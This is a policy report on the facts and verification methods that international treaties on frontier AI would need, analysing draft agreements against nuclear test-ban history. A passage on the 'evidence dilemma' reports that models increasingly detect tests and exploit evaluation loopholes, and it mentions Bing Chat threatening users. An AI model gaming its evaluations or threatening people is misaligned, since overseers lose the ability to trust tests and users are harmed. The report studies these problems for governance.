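# Closing Knowledge Gaps About Advanced AI Before International Agreements

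## What a binding agreement on advanced AI has to settle

An international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would be a treaty in which states accept limits on how they, and the companies under their jurisdiction, build or use the most capable AI systems. As of December 2026, no such treaty exists. Governments have signed declarations, companies have made promises, and the first treaty devoted to AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, does not address most of the hard questions. Unlike a declaration, a treaty with real limits must specify where those limits lie and how each party will check that the others comply. For much of this, the facts or methods are missing, or one government has them but its rivals don't trust them.

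### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the term covers different models each year. Developers train a model by using computers to process an enormous body of data and adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute by multiplying its number of weights by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just short of 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute threshold above which the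 European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Compute thresholds appeal to negotiators because large training runs need many specialised chips, which are physical objects that can be counted. But compute is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. A capability threshold is instead set at a level of measured ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks.

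Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Testers can evaluate one model thoroughly without knowing whether a rival state has a second, undeclared model.

### Declarations, accords and treaties

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. This rule separates treaties from everything else that governments sign. A government that ignores a declaration may be embarrassed, but it has broken no law. A voluntary accord can also be quite specific about conduct without creating a legal duty. One example is the "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Görgen (2026) complained in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that under this commitment no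 public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions.

States often negotiate treaties in stages. In a framework convention, they first agree on aims and institutions and leave specific duties to later protocols. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) gives the UN climate convention as the model. States adopted that convention in 1992 and added numerical emission targets in the Kyoto Protocol five years later. A protocol is a separate treaty, so a state can join the convention and stay out of the protocol, as the United States did with Kyoto.

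The technical annex sits below both. It holds numbers and lists, and parties can change it more easily than the main text. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, keeps its lists of chemicals in an annex. If the convention's executive council recommends a technical change to the annex, the change takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. An amendment to the main text requires a special conference and ratifications. AI thresholds become outdated quickly, so where a threshold is placed may matter nearly as much as its value.

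### What the text must fix

Whatever the layer, drafters of a binding agreement have nine things to write down somewhere. All nine have precedents in older treaties.

| Item | What drafters must answer | How an older treaty answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which activities and actors fall under the treaty? | The Chemical Weapons Convention covers all toxic chemicals except those for permitted purposes |
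| Definitions | What do the key words mean, precisely enough to settle a dispute? | In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a nuclear-weapon state is one that built and exploded a device before 1 January 1967 |
| Limits | What may no party do or exceed? | New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each |
| Exemptions | Who may do it anyway, and on what conditions? | A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may hold up to one tonne of the most tightly controlled chemicals for purposes such as medicine and protection |
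| Declarations by the parties | What must each party disclose about itself? | Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had 30 days to declare their stocks and plants |
| Verification | How do the others check? | New START gave each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year |
| Response to breaches | What happens to a cheat, and who decides? | The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council |
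| Amendment | How do the rules change? | Parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone can tighten its cuts by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them |
| Exit | Who may leave, and how fast? | A party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |

Some of the older answers don't transfer well to AI. A warhead is a distinct physical object, but what counts as one training run depends partly on how the work is recorded. A developer can train a model, pause, change the data and continue, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Unless the definition covers such cases, a developer can stay under a compute limit by splitting the work. An agreement that covers only publicly released models will also miss systems that a company or an army uses internally, and the most capable models are used only internally for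 at least some time.

Researchers who test dangerous capabilities need access to models that have them, so a treaty with no exemption for safety work would block research it depends on. But the same exemption would give a state that wants to continue banned development an obvious way to hide it. Withdrawal is also a worse problem than in the nuclear case in one respect, because a party that trained a model lawfully, or stole one, keeps the weights after it leaves, and the copies fit on ordinary storage devices.

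The nine items also constrain each other. If the agreement limits compute, inspectors must be able to count chips and account for their use. A capability limit requires someone to test the model itself, which means access to what states and companies guard most closely. The choice of limit therefore affects how intrusive inspections must be, and negotiators who settle the limit first may find that they have promised inspections nobody will allow.

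Verification matters most between rivals. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained, and that a pact with enforceable brakes could work without trust. How much confidence a state needs depends on what it would lose if the other side cheated for six months before anyone noticed, and nobody has a settled estimate of that loss for frontier AI.

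### Three kinds of knowledge gap

A knowledge gap here means a missing fact, method or shared acceptance of a fact that a treaty clause needs. This excludes many interesting open questions about AI, because answering them would not change the text of any treaty.

Some gaps are factual. If drafters want to use a compute threshold to keep a certain hacking ability out of reach, they need to know how much compute that ability will require in three years. That amount keeps falling as developers find ways to get the same performance from less compute, but how fast it will continue to fall is uncertain. The threshold could therefore work for years or be useless before the treaty enters into force.

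In other cases the facts exist, but nobody has a good enough method of establishing them. One example is workload verification, which means checking what computation a state's AI chips have carried out over, say, the past month. Inspectors have no method in routine use that confirms this without also exposing the owner's code, data or weights.

The remaining gaps concern whether all parties accept a finding. For example, an American government laboratory might test a Chinese model and find that it gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. The result may be correct, but Beijing has good reason to doubt it if American officials chose the questions, ran the test in secret and published only the score. A treaty can't rely on that result until both governments accept it, and a better American test won't persuade Beijing.

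The distinction matters because money spent on the wrong remedy is wasted. More experiments can supply a missing fact, while a missing method requires engineering. A lack of acceptance requires joint work, or testers whom both sides helped choose. A single clause can have all three problems at once.

*Advanced AI Governance*, a broad literature review, sorts the field into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options and work that prescribes policy. It finds more organised literature on the nature of the problem than literature drafting concrete proposals, which helps explain why so many diplomatic texts mention "verification" or "thresholds" without giving details. The review predates the diplomacy of 2026 and, by its author's estimate, captured at best about 70% of the work on many questions, so the imbalance may be smaller now.

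### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The most far-reaching binding agreement on AI between states is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. The United States, Canada and Japan also took part in the negotiations, but China did not. Parties must ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must maintain measures to identify, assess and reduce risks to those values, provide remedies when an AI system violates people's rights, and report to a conference of the parties. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

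The convention's omissions matter more for frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it largely excludes frontier models still in training. For private companies that don't act on a government's behalf, each party may apply the convention's duties directly or choose "other appropriate measures". The convention sets no compute or capability threshold and provides for no international inspectors. Measured against the nine items, it has a scope, definitions, wide exemptions, and procedures for reporting, amendment and exit, but almost nothing on limits or verification.

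The UN General Assembly prompted a burst of activity on AI in September 2026. The year before, it had set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text. The appeal is often called a 22-country declaration, and *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) uses that figure. The launch list has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, which leaves 20 states. They include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States or China.

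The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious request is that UN members "explore creating an international institution" that would write standards, make verification possible and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. Garekar reported this as a call for binding international oversight, but the word "binding" does not occur in the text, and "explore" is noncommittal.

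President Trump answered the next day, telling the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He likened people who warn about AI to people who had warned about global warming, and argued that whoever masters the technology first wins. He also promised that the Department of Justice would monitor AI (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*). That same morning, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks and for the leading countries to share information about emerging dangers.

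Part of the American position looks like a gap in acceptance, because Trump treats the warnings as false alarms and evidence from a source he trusted might in principle change that. Such evidence might not settle the argument about winning. A government that believes whoever masters AI first wins could accept every finding about its dangers and still refuse a treaty, unless it came to think that its rival would really be held back too. Research on verification addresses that worry, which research on risk alone probably doesn't.

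Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, took the superpower rivalry as given. He told the Assembly on 26 September that it was too late to call for a halt, but that states should consider "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" and perhaps a body with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He offered this as an idea to explore. Washington and Beijing had only begun trying to set up their own dialogue at the time. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, wanted countries to move faster. He proposed that each country license AI developers now and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

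The most recent significant text comes from a meeting that President Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and the American and Chinese governments are not on the list. Signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the text is too weak to enforce, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. That description is fair, because the declaration sets no penalties and no limits that a developer could be found to have exceeded.

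In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted on the day of the meeting with six governments, the signatories saw an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch posting a day later adds "verification" to the end of that list, but the declaration does not otherwise explain who would verify what. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

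The September appeal has the same omission, but on a more consequential point. Its signatories want an institution that convenes states when models cross capability thresholds. Before it could do so, governments would have to agree on which capabilities count, at what level, whose test to use, and what access to require to a model that its owner may not have disclosed.

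## Finding the missing knowledge by working through draft agreements

A close reading of one sentence in the September appeal raised four open questions about capability thresholds. Anyone can do the same with a treaty clause, and it works best on clauses with numbers, because a number rests on checkable claims about the world. Several groups of researchers have written such clauses. Governments are unlikely to adopt any of these drafts as they stand, but the drafts show what someone has to assume to write a rule at all.

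### The procedure

Start from the exact wording of a clause and list the factual claims that must hold for it to work. A clause that bans training runs above some number of FLOP relies on at least three. Models trained with less must be tolerably safe, two engineers must count the FLOP of the same run alike, and a rival must be able to notice a run that goes over. Then ask four questions about each claim:

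- Can drafters define its terms so that engineers from both sides, given the same facts, reach the same verdict?
- Can anyone measure it, even with full access to the chips, the code and the model?
- Can the other side observe it? A company knows its own training compute fairly exactly, while a foreign government may see only a building and a power line.
- Can the parties afford to check it? The price includes secrets that inspectors might carry off and useful work that the rule would stop.

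A "no" also shows whether the gap is one of fact, method or acceptance, and so which remedy it needs.

The last step, which is easy to skip, is to write down what result would count as an answer before any research starts. For the claim about noticing a rival's run, it could be that inspectors with the access the treaty gives them find nine out of ten hidden runs within a month, in trials that both sides designed. Negotiators may prefer eight out of ten, or a week. But they need some figure, because without one a reluctant government can always ask for another study, and an eager one can declare the matter settled after the first encouraging result.

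### A worked example

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit whose researchers think that superhuman AI built with current methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. In November 2025, its governance team published a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary on each, and has revised it since. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Readers who reject the researchers' forecast can still learn from the draft, because it gives specific numbers and the reasons for them.

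They write that many of the quantities "should still be treated only as guesses" and that many need further study before anyone finalises them. They don't list which ones, so the warning could apply to any figure in the text. In the commentary, they do say that the training limits will need revisiting, and they think the size of the smallest group of chips that a party must register may have to be halved.

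The draft defines superintelligence as any AI with such superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could measure this, because no test short of the event would confirm it, and a model that fails a test may have faced a poor one. Research on a better definition is probably not urgent, though, because the next line automatically counts any development that breaks the training limits without authorisation as an attempt to build superintelligence. The definition therefore has little practical effect, and a laboratory's legal position depends on its FLOP count.

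The definition becomes somewhat important again in Article XII. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), parties may respond to credible evidence of an attempt with sanctions and, in extreme cases, with targeted cyber or military action. A state outside the agreement never accepted the FLOP limits, so attacking its data centre for exceeding them would need a better justification than the agreement's own presumption.

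#### The training limits

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model. Runs above 10²² FLOP that stay within these limits need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.

The unit itself works well. Engineers count either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to less precise numbers. However, the definitions set limits for each run and don't specify whether compute from successive runs on the same model counts cumulatively. A developer could train a model further ten times, using 9 × 10²² FLOP each time, although the inspectors who have to approve each run would presumably notice.

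The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold has much weaker support. Scher and colleagues write that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels", so they chose a cautious number. It is a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of that year. They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they use compute as a proxy.

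One possible answer is an estimate of the least compute needed to produce a specific ability, such as breaking into a defended network without help. The estimate would have to be precise enough to choose between a threshold of 10²³ and one of 10²⁵ FLOP, and researchers would have to update it as training becomes more efficient. "How dangerous are models above 10²⁴ FLOP?" is a much worse question because no experiment could fully answer it.

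#### The chip register

Article V applies to any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, widely used Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips form one cluster if they share a site, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same task. Within 120 days, each party must find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

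The revised draft also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes), to stop developers from training across many small clusters. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets its limit by speed alone. A footnote to MIRI's *Article II*, that version's definitions page, says the limit is twice what the book calls clearly safe and "likely still safe for some time yet".

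An owner can count chips, so the clause passes on definition and measurement. Whether a rival can observe them depends on the size of the cluster, and Scher and colleagues give their own view of how hard each size is to find. Setting that beside some arithmetic is instructive. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second. If hidden chips run at half that speed, they reach the two prohibited limits in these times:

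| Hidden cluster | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (new model) | Time to 10²³ FLOP (further training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | Easy | 6 hours | Half an hour |
| 10,000 chips | Probably fairly easy | 2 days | 6 hours |
| 1,000 chips | Unclear | 3 weeks | 2 days |
| 100 chips | Difficult at about this size and below | 8 months | 3 weeks |
| 16 chips | Likely to be challenging | 4 years | 5 months |

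The worrying range is roughly 100 to 1,000 chips, which is enough to break the ban on new models in weeks or months but may be too few to find. Someone with 1,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run between two updates of the register. Someone with 16 chips would need years to break the ban on new models, but could break the limit on further training sooner.

So the useful question is whether inspectors with the treaty's powers can find a few hundred hidden chips within weeks, which is much narrower than whether states can track AI chips. A government could test this by hiding clusters of known sizes on its own territory, inviting a foreign team to look for them, and measuring the detection rate for each size. If the rate is poor, drafters can adjust the deadlines or the search powers. Scher and colleagues themselves mention a staged alternative, in which parties declare clusters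 above 100,000 chips within ten days, those above 10,000 in the next thirty days, and progressively smaller ones after that.

#### The research ban

Efficiency gains weaken any limit on compute, so Article VIII also restricts research. It covers research on training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the compute required, on training spread across distant sites, and on better AI chips or ways of making them. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

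This clause fails at the first question because its legal force depends on adverbs that have no numbers attached. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving by itself. Drafters could define "dramatically" as a threefold saving. But researchers learn how much a method saves by training models with it, which is the banned work, so a regulator would have to judge most proposals from their descriptions. A simple test would show whether that is workable. American and Chinese reviewers would separately assess the same hundred project descriptions, and the results would show how often they agree on what to ban.

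Observation is no easier. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical, and proposes interviews, monitoring of researchers' employment and auditors inside selected organisations. It also says that a few people with ordinary hardware might escape notice. In August 2025, the draft said that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves. By late 2026, models write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. A secret project therefore needs fewer skilled people than it did, so headcounts are less useful, and inspectors would also have to know what the models are working on.

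The authors admit that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and America's technological lead, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. They think the agreement is worth it because they consider the danger so great, but a government that considers the danger smaller may disagree.

### How other designs move the gaps

Changing only the institutions, with the same FLOP limits, changes part of the problem. In the main draft, both American and Chinese inspectors must approve a monitored run in writing. In the parallel version, MIRI gives the job to an international agency under a council of fifteen that mostly decides by majority, and the run may proceed if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. Under the main draft, each superpower sees the evidence for itself and can block any monitored run. Under the parallel version, both must trust an agency they don't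 control, and that agency must work quickly.

Larger design changes remove whole clauses. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional treaty. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would examine each model above a compute threshold during development, with access to its inner workings. Development would continue unless the institutes found an unacceptable risk, in which case the states would have to make sure that it paused.

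This treaty doesn't need to define superintelligence or ban research. It also doesn't need to specify a compute threshold at signing, since the institutes would set and revise it. This helps because the thresholds in the other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. Setting the threshold too low would also do less harm than under MIRI's ban, because developers would face unnecessary audits rather than a ban on harmless models.

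The drawback is that legal obligations now depend on a test result instead of a FLOP count, and the treaty doesn't define "unacceptable risk". Scholefield and colleagues say that evaluation is an immature science. Rewording a prompt can change a score considerably, and Britain's institute has stated that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. They also report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a worrying score may not show that a model is dangerous. A model that can't answer questions about biology is probably harmless in that respect, but one that can answer them may still be no help to someone trying to make a weapon. A government that wants to protect its leading company from a pause will make the same argument, with some justification. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade a sceptic, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could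 make a biological weapon.

It is also unclear whether states would accept each other's test results. The treaty would depend on this because institutes may get the deepest access only to models developed in their own country. American and British institutes have tested models together. When the proposal appeared, China had no official national institute, though five Chinese institutions covered similar functions between them.

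The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published a design that asks for even less at the start. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, want states to agree first on objectives, principles and a conference of the parties. An early protocol on safety would then sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems with negligible risk need no common rules, and those with manageable risk need a licence. Only an international joint laboratory may develop systems whose risk is tolerable, and nobody may develop those whose risk is unacceptable until adequate controls exist. (Scholefield and colleagues expressly reject an exemption for an international laboratory.)

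States could sign the convention with almost none of the technical gaps closed. The protocol requires more of that missing knowledge, because someone has to place each system in a tier. Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave that to the "best available science" and acknowledge that the methods are in their infancy. For comparison, they cite the nuclear industry, where the chance of severe core damage must typically stay below one in 10,000 per year, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

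Under this proposal, regulators would gather a reasonable range of risk estimates and act on the most conservative one until the science improves. The rule has the advantage of letting a treaty operate under uncertainty, but rival governments would still have to agree on whose estimates to believe. If three groups put a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 50, the highest estimate would decide the model's tier. Every government would therefore have a reason to fight over which groups count as reasonable.

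MIRI's draft, the conditional treaty and the safety protocol all depend on knowing who is using large amounts of computing power. Progress on closing this knowledge gap is therefore useful whichever design governments choose.

### Where the procedure goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably asking a question that is too broad. "Is verification possible?" has no single answer because it covers hundreds of situations, some easy and some hopeless. If nobody can describe a result that would settle a question, it needs to be split into narrower questions until somebody can describe such a result for each one.

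Other questions are precise, but no clause depends on their answers. For example, the year superintelligence will arrive affects how urgently governments want a treaty, but MIRI's limits would apply from the day of entry into force whether that year were 2028 or 2045. A planner can test whether a clause depends on a question by drafting it under two opposite answers. If the wording is the same, the treaty doesn't need the research, though it may be worth doing for other reasons.

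Sending scientists a political dispute is more damaging. They can try to estimate the chance that a model causes a disaster, but they can't discover how large a chance is unacceptable, or whether two states or fifteen should sit on a council. Cass-Beggs and colleagues have politicians set the tolerable level of risk and experts assess the systems. When one panel does both jobs, its members end up presenting their own preferences as findings, and the governments that lose will then distrust the scientific findings too. Some clauses, such as the conditions for ending a halt, mix political and scientific questions, and drafters have to separate these before assigning any research.

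The procedure also finds gaps only in clauses that somebody has written. MIRI's draft concentrates on preventing training. It mostly leaves out measures to control what a dangerous model does once it exists, which MIRI says would have to be more invasive. Working through several drafts helps, and so does asking what a determined cheat would do that no clause forbids.

### Ten gaps in the three drafts

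The last column gives a result that would close each gap. Most of these tests are suggestions, and negotiators might set the bar elsewhere.

| Gap | Clause affected | Kind | Present state | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least compute that produces a dangerous ability | Scher and colleagues, Article IV: ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Fact | Unknown, so the authors chose a cautious figure | An estimate for one named ability, accurate to within a factor of ten |
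| How to count repeated training of one model | Articles II and IV | Method | Limits apply to each run | A counting rule that gives engineers from both sides the same total from the same logs |
| Finding hidden clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips | Article V: chip register | Method | Unclear at 1,000 chips, difficult near 100 | Detection rates from blind searches with treaty powers |
| Telling what registered chips are doing | Article VII: checks on chip use | Method | Inspectors on site, or chips switched off; secure on-chip monitoring was two to five years away in 2025 | A trial in which inspectors catch a disguised training run and learn no secrets |
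| Where banned research begins | Article VIII | Method | Adverbs without numbers | High agreement between separate American and Chinese reviewers |
| Smallest team, with AI help, that could make a large efficiency gain | Article IX: checks on research | Fact | The authors' estimates count only people | Studies of past advances, and trials with AI agents on similar problems |
| What a worrying test score proves | Scholefield and colleagues: pause on unacceptable risk | Method | Tests can't certify safety, and a high score doesn't prove danger | Scores that predict the results of controlled trials with people |
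| Whether a rival accepts a national institute's result | The same treaty: model audits | Acceptance | American and British institutes have tested models jointly | Testers from rival states run one agreed test on the same model and sign one report |
| How to assign a system to a risk tier | Cass-Beggs and colleagues: four tiers | Fact and method | Methods in their infancy | Separate teams put the same systems in the same tiers |
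| Whose risk estimates count as reasonable | The same protocol: precautionary rule | Acceptance | No agreed set of estimators | A rule for choosing estimators, which states adopt before they see any estimates |

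## What must be known before signing and what can wait

Negotiators need to address some of these ten gaps before signing, or nobody could apply the text. If they insisted on closing all ten first, they would probably never sign anything. Researchers have argued for several years about how much evidence should come before rules on AI. Diplomats can learn from a longer record of treaties on nuclear tests, ozone and biological weapons, which countries signed despite large gaps in knowledge, with very different results.

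### The argument over waiting for evidence

The case for doing the research first is stronger for treaties than for ordinary laws. A parliament that sets a bad compute threshold can change it next year. To fix the same mistake in a treaty, a government needs the consent of other governments, which may now prefer the bad threshold, for instance because it spares their own companies. A limit that inspectors can't check may even be worse than no limit, since it restrains only the states that obey it.

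*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Waiting would be easier to defend if the evidence reliably got better with time. Bengio and colleagues give a reason to doubt that. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release. Some companies have already had to act without an answer. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. They had no proof that the models would.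 (A company can also drop its safeguards whenever it likes, which makes this an easier decision than signing a treaty.)

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) goes further, arguing that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from emerging. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, because opposing lawyers can use the documents in court. And a clean safety record is weak evidence that a new kind of accident won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster.

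Industries have also used the demand for evidence to delay action. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". That history is a good reason to be suspicious of requests for evidence, but it can't show that any particular request is insincere.

Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. Poor understanding can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting requirements sooner, because the reports improve that understanding. The paper lists 15 process measures, including outside risk assessments, records of where a company's computing clusters are,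 and protection for whistleblowers.

This reasoning applies less well between rival states. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of an unnecessary registration duty practically negligible, since a few companies would do some extra paperwork. But a government that tells a rival where its chips are may be giving that rival a list of targets.

Casper and colleagues were responding to a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policy. They found the article's milestones too vague to act on and objected that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to industry. A fuller version of the article, with 20 authors, appeared in *Science* in July 2025. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* presents that version as a plan for gathering more evidence now.

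Bommasani's group concedes that industries have used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, but argues that good policy produces the missing evidence through tests before release, disclosure of safety practices, incident reports and legal protection for outside researchers. Casper and colleagues list most of these measures too. The two groups disagree mainly about how to set limits. Bommasani's group wants policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines, and warns against relying entirely on compute thresholds. Casper and colleagues think those thresholds may be the only workable substitute until governments can evaluate systems well.

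So both camps would accept early duties to report and test. They are much less helpful on a treaty that limits what states may build, for which the older treaties are a better guide.

### Nuclear tests: 38 years from experts to treaty

In the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union wanted to outlaw nuclear tests first and set up controls afterwards, because inspectors without a treaty looked like spies. The United States wanted the controls first, because a closed society could test in secret. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that in April 1958 President Eisenhower called for technical studies as "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow, but the Americans meant that experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

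The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, calls it in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts agreed that tests in the air and at sea were easy to detect. Underground tests were much harder, because earthquakes also produce seismic waves, and the experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of 1 kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. The delegations settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships, which would identify 90% of events above 5 kilotons, roughly a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. They left open who would decide on inspecting events the network could not identify.

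Treaty talks began that October, and by January new American data had undone the compromise. The same network now seemed reliable only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. The Soviets asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money on finding ways around it. Anyone who tests AI verification by trying to defeat it should expect the same question.

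Romney's estimate was badly wrong. By the early 1970s, it was apparent that the true number was about zero. In the meantime, the parties had haggled over inspections. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, and by early 1963 it would have accepted 8 to 10, while Khrushchev offered two or three. In July 1963 they set underground tests aside and within ten days agreed to ban tests everywhere else. The Limited Test Ban Treaty has five short articles. It has no provisions on verification because the parties assumed that their own instruments would be enough.

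The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Ringdal (1987) found that the treaty had moved testing underground without significantly reducing the number of explosions.

By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963. This was partly because a government panel had obtained roughly $18 million a year for improvements, whereas American funding for basic seismology had been about $0.7 million a year before 1960. The most useful way to tell an explosion from an earthquake came just too late for the negotiators. It compares waves through the Earth's interior with waves along its surface. Richards and Zavales add that the great improvements came from monitoring the underground tests that the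 1963 treaty had left legal. A pessimistic technical estimate helped to block a comprehensive ban for a generation, though the ban also had opponents, especially in the US Senate.

One episode, though, suggests that some facts must be known before signing. In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons. Later measurements put it at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The Soviets would have accepted a limit four times stricter for themselves than for the Americans, and neither side would have known. A treaty on AI could repeat the mistake if it limited, say, a data centre's electricity use, because some chips do far more computation per unit of electricity than others.

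In July 1974 the two governments tried signing first. They agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they still had to agree on verification before they could ratify the treaty (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). The conversion problem also came back. An analyst who used the Nevada scale to judge a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would have estimated about 470 kilotons, according to the formulas in Richards and Zavales. In the 1980s Washington accused Moscow of likely violations.

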